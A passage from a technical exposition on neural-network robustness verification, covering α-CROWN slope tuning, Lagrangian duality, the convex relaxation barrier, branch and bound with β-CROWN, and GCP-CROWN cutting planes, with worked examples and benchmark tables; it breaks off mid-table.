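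The second reason arises when the verifier also tunes the pre-activation bounds. Each hidden neuron's l and u come from separate backward passes, so they depend on slopes in earlier layers. They also determine the upper line, whose height at z = 0 is u|l|/(u + |l|). With u = 1 and a coefficient of −1, this contributes −|l|/(1 + |l|) to the bound, which is a convex function of |l|. If |l| is linear in an earlier slope, the contribution is also convex in that slope, and ascent from different starting points can end at different local maxima. The bound can also jump when l reaches zero, because the neuron becomes stable and the verifier replaces its two lines with the exact function.

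Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, prove that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers (more than one hidden layer). LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe it the same way. Non-convexity does not affect soundness, since every choice of slopes yields valid pre-activation bounds and hence a valid final bound, but it means that gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best one.

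Tuning the pre-activation bounds tightens the relaxation of every later layer, so the tuned bound can be tighter than the bound from a linear program that keeps the original pre-activation bounds.

### The α-CROWN algorithm

The method in *Fast and Complete*, by Xu and colleagues, became known as α-CROWN. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes it as the leading bound-propagation method with tunable relaxations and the basis of the verifier that won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

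1. Run CROWN once with a fixed rule for the slopes, and use these slopes as starting values.
2. Propagate the bounds backwards with the current slopes and concretise them with the dual norm.
3. Differentiate the resulting bound with respect to the slopes.
4. Take a step uphill and clip every slope to [0, 1].
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is positive, stops improving or the budget of steps runs out.

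*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states that T tuning steps add T full backward passes. With T = 0, the method reduces to DeepPoly, which uses fixed slopes.

The usual implementation is the auto_LiRPA library. According to its *Bound Options*, the default optimiser is Adam, a gradient method that scales each variable's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The step size starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 2% per iteration. Adam's first step is about the same length for any gradient size, so it would happen to take network A's slope to ½ from either 0 or 1. A first step of half the allowed range is evidently meant for quick, coarse tuning, and the step size is still 0.33 after 20 iterations.

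The library keeps the best result by default, but it starts recording only after half of the planned iterations, so a good early value can be lost. Its documentation also has a misprint in the starting rule, which sets the slope to 1 if the upper line's slope exceeds 1. That never happens for an unstable neuron. The threshold that matches CROWN's area rule is 1/2.

A more important default is that the library tunes only the last layer's bounds and leaves the pre-activation bounds as CROWN computed them. Each step then needs a backward pass only for the margins, rather than for the margins and every hidden neuron.

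The best slopes also depend on which quantity the verifier is bounding. CROWN uses the same lines for a given neuron in every backward pass. Lyu and colleagues instead let each neuron in a later layer have its own choice of lines in the earlier ones. They also proved that as long as all passes share one fixed pair of lines per neuron, solving the corresponding linear program can't improve on CROWN's closed formula, so any improvement has to come from changing the lines.

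Storing separate slopes for each neuron being bounded takes memory, such as the 1.5 gigabytes used for a small MNIST network. auto_LiRPA therefore has an option that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes when the verifier bounds them, which gives slightly looser bounds.

Tuning also suits graphics processors because many problems can run in parallel. The program sums the bounds of all the problems in a batch and runs gradient ascent on the sum. As long as each problem has its own slopes, the gradient of the sum splits into the separate gradients, so one run of the optimiser tunes them all. Xu and colleagues ran up to 400 cases at a time.

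LeCates and Wu wrote a C++ version, called Luna, that also tunes the slopes for the pre-activation bounds. Their objective contains only the output bounds, so the slopes used for hidden neurons receive a gradient indirectly, through the effect of l and u on later lines. The optimiser may therefore loosen a hidden neuron's bounds if that improves the objective for the moment, and more neurons may then become unstable. To prevent this, Luna compares each new pre-activation bound with the best one so far and uses the tighter one. It computes the gradient as if it had used the new bound, because the slopes behind a rejected bound would otherwise get a gradient of zero and could never improve. The result is not the true gradient, but the output bound is still valid because both pre-activation bounds are valid.

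### How much tuning gains

Before α-CROWN, Lyu and colleagues tuned the lines by projected gradient steps. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, tuning raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 6.5% with five layers and by 31% with twenty. Small losses in each layer add up, so tuning can recover more in a deeper network.

The gains were larger for sigmoid networks, where the tangent points of the bounding lines can also be tuned. On a twelve-layer sigmoid network for diagnosing electric drives, the certified radius rose by 93%. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 ReLUs per layer, the change ranged from a 0.6% loss to a 17% gain.

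They compared this with a linear-programming method that can use two lower lines per ReLU, and timed both on the same model of processor. For a five-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0261. Tuning raised it to 0.0276 in 10 seconds per image, and the linear program raised it to 0.0278 in 446 seconds. Tuning therefore achieved most of the linear program's improvement in about a fortieth of the time.

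Xu and colleagues put tuned bounds inside a branch-and-bound verifier. They tested it on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 ReLUs (Base), 6,244 (Wide) and 3,756 (Deep). Each task was to prove that no ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size makes the network score one particular wrong label above the correct one. The verifier took 100 gradient steps on the original problem and up to 10 on each subproblem, with a limit of one hour per task.

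Two of the competing verifiers, BaBSR and GNN-online, bound their cases with linear programs. BaBSR chooses which neuron to split by a simple rule, while GNN-online uses a trained graph neural network. A third verifier combines BaBSR's rule with Lagrangian decomposition, a bounding method that runs on a graphics processor. The table gives the average time per task in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

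| Tasks | BaBSR | GNN-online | Lagrangian decomposition | α-CROWN bounds | Speed-up over BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 (0%) | 207 (0%) | 15.7 (0%) | 11.9 (0%) | 44 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 (0%) | 638 (0.4%) | 51.9 (0.4%) | 42.0 (0%) | 32 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 (35%) | 1,255 (16%) | 628 (13%) | 634 (13%) | 4.5 |
| Wide | 3,326 (50%) | 1,642 (19%) | 511 (11%) | 375 (8.5%) | 8.9 |
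| Deep | 2,855 (54%) | 1,846 (18%) | 230 (4.4%) | 81.6 (1.6%) | 35 |

The speed-up over GNN-online, the better of the two linear-programming verifiers, ranges from 2 times on the hard tasks to 23 times on the Deep network. The one-hour time limit reduces these ratios. If the averages count a timeout as 3,600 seconds, timeouts account for about 470 of α-CROWN's 634 seconds on the hard tasks, and BaBSR's true times are longer than the table shows. The speed-up over Lagrangian decomposition is much smaller, and there is none on the hard tasks.

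On the easy tasks, which both methods finished, α-CROWN went through 2,589 cases on average and BaBSR through 585. α-CROWN still finished sooner because it handled each case about 200 times faster.

Part of that speed comes from the graphics processor, which BaBSR can't use. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran their verifier on a single processor core, where it was still significantly faster than BaBSR and roughly level with GNN-online. A second test separated tuning from batching:

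| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 522 s | 1,335 s | 2,875 s | 3,326 s | 2,855 s |
| Batches, slopes not tuned | 587 s | 1,470 s | 3,014 s | 3,457 s | 2,999 s |
| Tuned slopes, one split at a time | 94 s | 362 s | 1,384 s | 737 s | 287 s |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 11.9 s | 42.0 s | 634 s | 375 s | 81.6 s |

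The clearest evidence for tuning comes from comparing the verifier with and without it. Without tuning, the verifier was slower than the linear programs on all five sets, even with a graphics processor working on hundreds of cases at once, because the bounds were too loose to close the cases. Tuning alone made it 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR.

The benefit of also tuning the pre-activation bounds is less clear. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on eleven benchmarks from the 2025 competition, giving both 20 iterations and a step size of 0.5. On a graphics processor, Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast. Its output intervals were narrower on six benchmarks, equally wide on four, and wider on one by less than 0.1%. The largest difference was about 10%, and most were below 4%. Both programs otherwise used their default settings, under which auto_LiRPA doesn't tune pre-activation bounds.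 If that default applied here, joint tuning helped little on most of these networks, at least within 20 steps.

For activations other than ReLU, the number of properties certified depends on the choice of tunable lines as well as on the tuning. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* tests an alternative to α-CROWN's hand-designed lines on networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The alternative lines certified more properties than α-CROWN's, both before and after tuning. Tuning raised the number of certified properties considerably, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

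## How tight the tuned bound can become

Tuning the slopes recovered network A's exact minimum, but that result relied on a single hidden layer whose unstable neurons all had non-negative output weights. In most networks the tuned bound stops rising before reaching the true minimum. With fixed pre-activation bounds, its limit is the value of a linear program, and several methods that look quite different from gradient ascent on slopes have the same limit. The reason is easiest to see through Lagrangian duality, which Dvijotham and colleagues applied to verification in 2018.

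### A multiplier for every equation

A network with L hidden layers computes z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k and a_k = ReLU(z_k), starting from a_0 = x, and its margin is vᵀa_L + d. The verifier has to minimise the margin subject to these equations. The Lagrangian method drops the equations and adds their violations to the objective, each weighted by a multiplier:

D(μ, λ) = min of [ vᵀReLU(z_L) + d + Σ μ_kᵀ(z_k − W_k a_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ λ_kᵀ(a_k − ReLU(z_k)) ].

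The first sum runs over all hidden layers and the second over all but the last. In the minimum, x ranges over the perturbation set C, and each z and a ranges over an interval already found by a method that needs less computation. No other constraint links the layers, so the problem splits into small ones that can each be solved with a formula.

- The input appears only in −(W₁ᵀμ₁)ᵀx. This is the norm-ball problem, with minimum −(W₁ᵀμ₁)ᵀx₀ − ε‖W₁ᵀμ₁‖_q.
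- Each pre-activation appears only in μz − λReLU(z), with z between l and u. This function has two straight pieces, so for an unstable neuron the minimum is the smallest of its values at l, 0 and u, which are μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u. (In the last hidden layer, −v takes the place of λ.)
- The outputs of the earlier layers appear only in (λ_k − W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1})ᵀa_k. They range over a box, so the box formula gives the minimum.

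D is the sum of these minima and the constant d − Σ b_kᵀμ_k. The method also covers other activations. For a sigmoid or tanh neuron, the candidate minimisers are the two ends of the interval and any points between them where the derivative of the function being minimised is zero.

Any multipliers, positive or negative, give a valid bound. Each input x in C, together with the values it produces inside the network, is one of the candidates in the minimum. This candidate satisfies every equation, so the added terms are zero and the expression equals m(x). The minimum can't be higher than that, so D(μ, λ) ≤ m(x) for every x in C. This property is called weak duality.

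D is also concave at any depth, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in the multipliers. Slope tuning has this guarantee only for networks with one hidden layer. The supergradient is the list of violations at the minimising values, so it is zero when the values chosen separately for each layer agree.

In network A, the multipliers μ₁ = −α and μ₂ = −1 give the earlier bound, 1.2 − |2α − 1| − |α + 0.5|, for any α between 0 and 1. Setting both multipliers to zero removes the link between the layers and gives −0.3, the result of interval propagation. A slope outside the allowed range no longer makes the bound invalid, so the multipliers don't need clipping. For example, μ₁ = ½ corresponds to a slope of −½ and lowers the first neuron's term to −1.5 and D to −2.3, which is a loose but valid bound.

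### What the dual certified

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method mainly on tanh and sigmoid networks, because for ReLU it reduces to a linear program that others had already studied. They set a limit of 300 seconds for each problem, meaning one image and one wrong label. They compared it with a method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that handles only one hidden layer and uses semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation.

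For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2/255, the certified upper limit on the error rate nearly matched the error rate that an attack achieved, leaving few examples undecided. The semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. On CIFAR-10, Dvijotham and colleagues certified part of the test set for a network trained on attacked images. They believed this was the first non-trivial result of its kind on that dataset, but conceded that the network was rather poor. At larger radii, such as 0.1 on MNIST, earlier work had stronger results, but only for networks trained specifically to tighten the bound used in that work.

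They also certified properties other than a fixed label. One network used a software project's recent history to predict whether the project would pass 40 commits within 250 days. The adversary could change each input feature by up to 3% every day, and the verifier bounded how often the prediction could flip over the whole period. It first found which labels the adversary could reach each day, then used dynamic programming to find the sequence with the most flips.

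### The backward pass as a choice of multipliers

Wong and Kolter's dual, from about the same time, has constraints that tie each layer's multipliers to the next layer's. Their method satisfies these constraints by construction. It starts with λ_L = −v. For each unstable neuron, it sets μ = αλ if λ is negative and μ = λu/(u − l) if λ is positive. It then sets λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k and continues with the layer before. This is backward bound propagation with the signs reversed, and the multipliers are the coefficients that the backward pass computes. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the recursion reproduces Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the slopes.

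With this construction, the bound is no longer concave in the remaining variables. The earlier example ReLU(ReLU(x) − ½) had the bound −α₂(α₁ + ½), which is not concave in the slopes. In terms of the multipliers μ₂ = −α₂ and μ₁ = −α₁α₂, the same bound is μ₁ + ½μ₂, which is linear. The non-concavity in this example therefore comes entirely from writing the multipliers as products of slopes. Dvijotham's dual avoids it but has about two multipliers per neuron to optimise, while the backward pass has at most one slope per neuron.

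*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a concave dual with only one multiplier per hidden neuron. It makes two copies of every pre-activation, one as the output of its linear layer and one as the input of its ReLU, and attaches a multiplier ρ to the constraint that the copies are equal. Each subproblem combines a ReLU layer with the linear layer after it and still has a closed-form solution. The paper proves that, for ReLU networks, using the multipliers μ from Dvijotham's dual as ρ always gives a bound at least as good as the one μ gives in Dvijotham's dual.

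The two duals were compared in the same branch-and-bound verifier, with the number of steps adjusted so that each took about the same time per bound. The table gives the average time per property on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with the share of properties that ran past one hour in brackets. The proximal version of the decomposition adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement between copies, so the best step size can be computed by formula.

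| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial linear-program solver | 1,589 s (10.6%) | 2,912 s (50.7%) | 3,007 s (54.0%) |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 s (6.5%) | 1,049 s (20.0%) | 509 s (9.6%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient steps | 377 s (5.8%) | 920 s (18.0%) | 390 s (7.2%) |
| Decomposition, proximal steps | 369 s (5.8%) | 891 s (18.0%) | 385 s (6.8%) |

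The better dual cuts the running time by 14% to 24%. Most of the speed advantage over the commercial solver comes from solving hundreds of problems at once on a GPU, while the solver ran on a single CPU core.

The paper gives the wrong minimiser for an ℓ2 ball with centre x̄. It prints x̄ + √ε·ρ₁/‖ρ₁‖₂, but the function to minimise is −ρ₁ᵀW₁x, so the minimiser is x̄ + ε·W₁ᵀρ₁/‖W₁ᵀρ₁‖₂. A program that evaluated the objective at the printed point could report a value above the true minimum and so issue a false certificate.

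### Why the duals share a limit

All of these methods, run to their optimum with the same pre-activation bounds, give the same number. It is the value of the linear program that replaces each equation a = ReLU(z) of an unstable neuron by three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u. Dvijotham's dual uses the true ReLU, but each neuron's subproblem minimises μz − λa, which is linear in (z, a), so replacing the graph by its convex hull leaves the minimum unchanged. The dual therefore gives the same bound with the true ReLU as with the triangle. Dvijotham and colleagues prove this equivalence for ReLU, and Salman and colleagues extend it to sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, with the convex hull of each activation's graph in place of the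 triangle.

The lower bound a ≥ αz, with slope α between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. As Xu and colleagues note, the best choice of slopes therefore gives the value of the linear program that uses the same pre-activation bounds.

A small network shows how this value can fall short. Let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and let network B have the margin

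m(x) = 1.2 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂).

The smallest margin is 0.2, so the prediction is robust. The one unstable neuron has exact pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1, and its output weight is negative, so the verifier uses the upper line ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1). The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0.7 − ½x₁ − ½x₂, which has no slope to tune and reaches its minimum of −0.3 at (1, 1). At that point the neuron's input and true output are both 0, but the triangle allows any output up to ½.

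According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so rewriting such a network can't make the bound exact.

### How much the limit costs

The linear program's value still depends on the pre-activation bounds, so a fair test of the limit needs the tightest bounds available. Salman and colleagues computed them layer by layer, solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and then solved a final one for the margin. They ran this procedure, LP-ALL, on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time.

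They compared LP-ALL with Wong and Kolter's single backward pass, projected gradient descent, and an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming. The exact solver adds an on-or-off variable for each unstable neuron and was run with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as shares of test images under ℓ∞ perturbations. The attack column gives the share that were misclassified or successfully attacked, and the last two columns give the share that each method failed to certify. The exact solver's result is a range where it ran out of time.

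| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

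In the third row, LP-ALL failed to certify 61.6% of the images, although at most 34.4% are vulnerable or misclassified. So for at least 27% of the test set, the prediction was correct and robust but the best relaxation of this kind couldn't prove it. Replacing the fast backward pass with LP-ALL closed at most about a quarter of the gap. A weak attack doesn't explain the rest, because wherever the exact solver finished, its result was within three percentage points of the attack's.

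The bound can be tighter for networks trained on it. LP-ALL is almost exact for the network in the last row, but that network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest radius each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the attack found counterexamples at radii 1.5 to 5 times the certified ones for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the table. They called the limit a convex relaxation barrier because it applies to every method that relaxes each activation separately.

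### Better pre-activation bounds

The limit moves if the verifier also tunes its pre-activation bounds. For example, let S be the sum of network A's two hidden outputs, which is at least 1 over the whole ball, and take the margin

M = S − ReLU(S − 0.8).

The ReLU is always on, so M is 0.8 everywhere. But CROWN's default slope gives S − 0.8 a lower limit of −1.3 and an upper limit of 3.7, so the neuron is treated as unstable. The upper line is then 0.74S + 0.37, which gives M ≥ 0.26S − 0.37. With this relaxation, even an exact linear program gives a lower bound on M of only −0.11. Changing the first-layer slope to ½ raises the lower limit to 0.2, which makes the neuron stable and the bound exactly 0.8.

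Dvijotham and colleagues suggested an early version of this, in which the verifier applies their dual to each hidden neuron and uses the improved bounds in the final problem.

Joint tuning still can't give a tighter bound than LP-ALL. Narrower limits l and u give a triangle that lies inside the old one, so the linear programs at each layer yield limits at least as tight as any choice of slopes could, and the final program yields a bound at least as tight. In network B the limits are exact from the start, so the bound remains −0.3.

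### Relaxations over several neurons

Network B needs a constraint that the triangle lacks. Since x₁ is at most 1, the output of the unstable neuron satisfies

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Substituting this gives m ≥ 1.2 − x₂ − (1 − x₂) = 0.2, which is exact. The constraint links the unstable neuron's output to x₂, which reaches the output through a second, stable neuron. Such constraints are called multi-neuron relaxations. The first such method jointly constrained only unstable neurons, so with just one it reduces to the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues therefore study a stronger version that also includes stable neurons, and show that it exactly bounds the maximum of any number of inputs.

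Bunel and colleagues did not use such relaxations in 2020 because the known descriptions need either a quadratic number of variables or up to exponentially many constraints. A follow-up, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), argues that the same decomposition could make tighter relaxations practical. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) limits the computation by generating multi-neuron constraints only for a small, heuristically chosen set of neurons.

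Unlimited computing time wouldn't make these relaxations exact either. Mao and colleagues prove this with an example in which x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1 and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Their average, (1, 1), is in the convex hull of the first layer's outputs, although no input produces it. Even the tightest convex relaxation of the first layer must include this point, and a relaxation that treats layers one at a time cannot exclude it later. The network's output at (1, 1) would be 0, so the lower bound is 0 or less.

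The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, even for relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers together. Multi-neuron relaxations can become exact if one first adds suitable neurons to the network, without changing its function, or cuts the input set into convex pieces. Single-neuron relaxations can't be made exact by adding neurons, and they need more pieces when the input set is cut. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a one-layer network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly.

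### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation describes a ReLU by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the quadratic equation a(a − z) = 0, which holds only when the output is either zero or equal to the input. It then replaces every product of two variables by an entry of a matrix and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of true products would be. Because the matrix has an entry for each pair of neurons, the relaxation captures how neurons in the same layer vary together, which the triangles do not.

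Salman and colleagues point out that semidefinite relaxations are tighter than the triangle relaxation in some cases but can be looser in others, such as when a layer has only one neuron. Scale is a larger problem. According to Chiu and colleagues, semidefinite methods still require too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers, and they take too long to compute the tight pre-activation bounds that deep networks need for every hidden neuron. SDP-CROWN, a later compromise, incorporates part of the semidefinite relaxation into bound propagation for ℓ2 perturbations.

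### When more gradient steps cannot help

When α tuning stalls at a negative bound and every attack fails, solving the linear program once with the same pre-activation bounds shows whether further tuning is worthwhile. If the linear program's value is clearly higher than the tuned bound, the optimiser has stopped too early or reached a poor local maximum, and smaller steps or a different starting point may help. If the two values nearly agree, no choice of slopes can raise the bound much further.

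The linear program's solution also proves this limit. For network B, the solution is the input (1, 1) with hidden output ½, which satisfies all the triangle's inequalities and has a relaxed margin of −0.3. Every bound that relies on the triangle is therefore at most −0.3, whatever the optimiser, step size or number of steps.

The next step is to tune the pre-activation bounds, particularly in a deep network. If the network is small enough, running LP-ALL shows how much this could improve the final bound. If the bound is still negative under LP-ALL, certification requires information that no single triangle contains. This can come from constraints over several neurons, a semidefinite relaxation, or splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases. Splitting is enough for network B. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 1.2 − x₁, and if x₁ ≤ x₂, it is 1.2 − x₂, so the exact minimum is 0.2 in both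 cases.

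## Adding constraints by splitting, cutting and clipping

Network B was robust, but no choice of slopes could prove it, because the triangle relaxation let its one unstable neuron's output be too large. Verifiers overcome this limit by adding constraints to the relaxation. If the constraints are linear, each one enters the bound through a multiplier, and the dual norm still solves the inner problem exactly.

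A third example, network C, has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, like network A, and the margin

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₂,

where a shortcut carries x₂ to the output. The neuron's pre-activation ranges over [−3, 3] and its output weight is negative, so the verifier uses the upper line, x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5. This gives m(x) ≥ 1.5 − x₁ + x₂, whose minimum is −0.5 at (1, −1). The actual margin at that point is 0.5, the smallest in the whole box. The bound contains no slope that could close this gap.

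### Branch and bound

The verifier can instead split the problem into two cases. If the neuron is on, the margin is 3 − 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is at least 0.5 on the box. If it is off, the margin is 3 + 1.5x₂, which is at least 1.5. Every input belongs to one of the cases, so the smaller bound, 0.5, is a lower bound on the network's margin, and in this example it is exact.

Branch and bound repeats this step on larger networks:

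1. Bound the margin for the whole problem and stop if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create one case where it is on and one where it is off.
3. Bound both cases and discard those with a positive bound.
4. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

If the verifier stops early, the smallest bound over all cases is still a valid bound for the network. Wang and colleagues use their verifier this way when they want a quick, incomplete answer.

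Because the number of cases can grow exponentially, it matters which neuron the verifier splits. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from that estimate, runs bound propagation on each and picks the one with the best resulting bound. A verifier can also halve the input box along one coordinate. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance prototypes, whereas verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons.

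### A multiplier for each split

Network C was easy because the verifier could minimise each case's linear function over the whole box and still get a positive number. In network A's off case, the margin is −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2, and its minimum over the box is −0.3 at (1, −1). But the neuron's pre-activation is 1 there, so this point belongs to the on case. Similarly, the on case's margin has a minimum over the box of −1.3 at (−1, −1), where the neuron is off.

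The slopes 0 and 1 gave the same two numbers without any splitting. The verifier has fixed the only unstable neuron and still can't certify the prediction. Branch and bound is therefore incomplete if the bounds ignore the constraints that define the cases.

In the off case, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product β(2x₁ + x₂) is then zero or negative, so adding it to the margin can only lower the margin on that case. It follows that the margin in the off case is at least

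min over the box of [−x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2 + β(2x₁ + x₂)] = 1.2 − |2β − 1| − |β + 0.5|.

This is −0.3 at β = 0 and 0.2 at β = ½, which is the true minimum. In the on case, the verifier subtracts β(2x₁ + x₂) instead, and β = ½ again gives 0.2.

The formula for the off case is the earlier bound for network A with β in place of α. When a neuron's pre-activation z is known to be at most zero, the line βz lies on or below the ReLU for every β ≥ 0, so the multiplier β acts as a slope with no upper limit.

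For a linear bound wᵀx + c and a constraint gᵀx + h ≤ 0, the best bound of this kind over a norm ball is

max over β ≥ 0 of [(w + βg)ᵀx₀ + c + βh − ε‖w + βg‖_q].

The expression is concave in β, and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound, but a negative β can give an invalid one. In network C's on case, β = −1 turns the linear function into 3 + 1.5x₂, and the resulting bound is 1.5, which is above the true minimum of 0.5.

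Multipliers also detect empty cases. Suppose gᵀx + h is at least some positive δ everywhere in the ball, so that no input satisfies the constraint. The bound is then at least βδ plus the minimum of wᵀx + c over the ball, which grows without limit as β increases. Gradient ascent on β soon makes the bound positive and closes the case.

### β-CROWN

In deeper layers, a neuron's pre-activation is not linear in the input, so the verifier can't add the constraint directly to the final linear function. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds it during the backward pass. When the pass reaches the pre-activations of a layer, β-CROWN adds β_j to the coefficient of z_j if neuron j is off in the case being bounded, and subtracts β_j if it is on. The rest of the pass carries these terms back to the input.

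We use the network from the previous section, with L hidden layers and margin vᵀa_L + d. We write ĉ_k for the coefficients of layer k's outputs and c_k for those of its pre-activations. The pass starts with ĉ_L = v and uses ĉ_k = W_{k+1}ᵀc_{k+1} for the earlier layers. At each neuron, it converts the coefficient ĉ_j into c_j as follows.

| State of neuron j | Coefficient c_j |
|---|---|
| Always on | ĉ_j |
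| Always off | 0 |
| Split, on case | ĉ_j − β_j |
| Split, off case | β_j |
| Unstable, ĉ_j ≥ 0 | α_jĉ_j |
| Unstable, ĉ_j < 0 | u_jĉ_j/(u_j − l_j) |

The dual objective is then

g(α, β) = (W₁ᵀc₁)ᵀx₀ − ε‖W₁ᵀc₁‖_q + d + Σ b_kᵀc_k − Σ u_jl_jĉ_j/(u_j − l_j),

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons with ĉ_j < 0. The verifier raises g by a few supergradient steps, keeping each α between 0 and 1 and each β at zero or above. With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best value equals that of the linear program with the triangles and the split constraints.

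### Cutting planes

Each split can double the number of cases. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies, together with the values it produces in the network, but that excludes some of the false points allowed by the relaxation. Network C has the cut

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.5.

If the neuron is off, the left side is zero and the right side is at least −0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 0. If it is on, the inequality reduces to 1.5x₁ ≤ 1.5. Replacing the upper line with this cut gives m(x) ≥ 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The right side has a minimum of 0.5, so the cut makes the split unnecessary.

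Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended β-CROWN to arbitrary cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each unstable neuron an on-off variable s_j, relaxed to the range from 0 to 1, and accepts any set of inequalities

Σ (H_kz_k + G_ka_k + Q_ks_k) ≤ t,

which may combine neurons from different layers. β-CROWN is the special case in which H_k contains 1 or −1 for each split neuron and everything else is zero.

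Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. The backward pass adds G_kᵀβ to the output coefficients ĉ_k and H_kᵀβ to the pre-activation coefficients c_k. For an unstable neuron, let p_j = max(−ĉ_j, 0) and let q_j be its entry of Q_kᵀβ. Then

c_j = α_j max(ĉ_j, 0) − π_j + (H_kᵀβ)_j,

where π_j is (u_jp_j − q_j)/(u_j − l_j), clipped to the range from 0 to p_j. For an ℓ∞ ball, the objective is

g(α, β) = (W₁ᵀc₁)ᵀx₀ − ε‖W₁ᵀc₁‖₁ + d + Σ b_kᵀc_k − βᵀt + Σ min(l_jπ_j, q_j),

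with the last sum over the unstable neurons.

The theorem in the paper has two misprints that could lead to false certificates. The first puts x₀ inside the norm and omits the value at the centre, so in the notation above the first two terms become −ε‖(W₁ᵀc₁)ᵀx₀‖₁. If x₀ is zero, this expression vanishes and the bound ignores the perturbation. For network A with radius 1.3 and α = ½, the bound would be 1.2, although the smallest margin is −0.1. The second misprint is in the formula for π_j, where +q_j should be −q_j. This error can make the bound too high when q_j is negative. Minimising the Lagrangian in the paper's appendix gives the norm term and the sign used here.

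The cuts come from a general-purpose mixed-integer programming solver. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that such a solver sometimes settled problems on which specialised verifiers ran out of time, and that it needed little branching because its cuts were strong. They turned off the solver's branching and ran it on the CPU, while branch and bound ran on the GPU and picked up new cuts as they arrived. The solver derives all its cuts from the unsplit problem, so they are valid in every case that splitting produces. The verifier works on the easiest cases first, leaving the hard ones until better cuts are available.

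The table shows average times on the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour. The share of timeouts is in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, linear programs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
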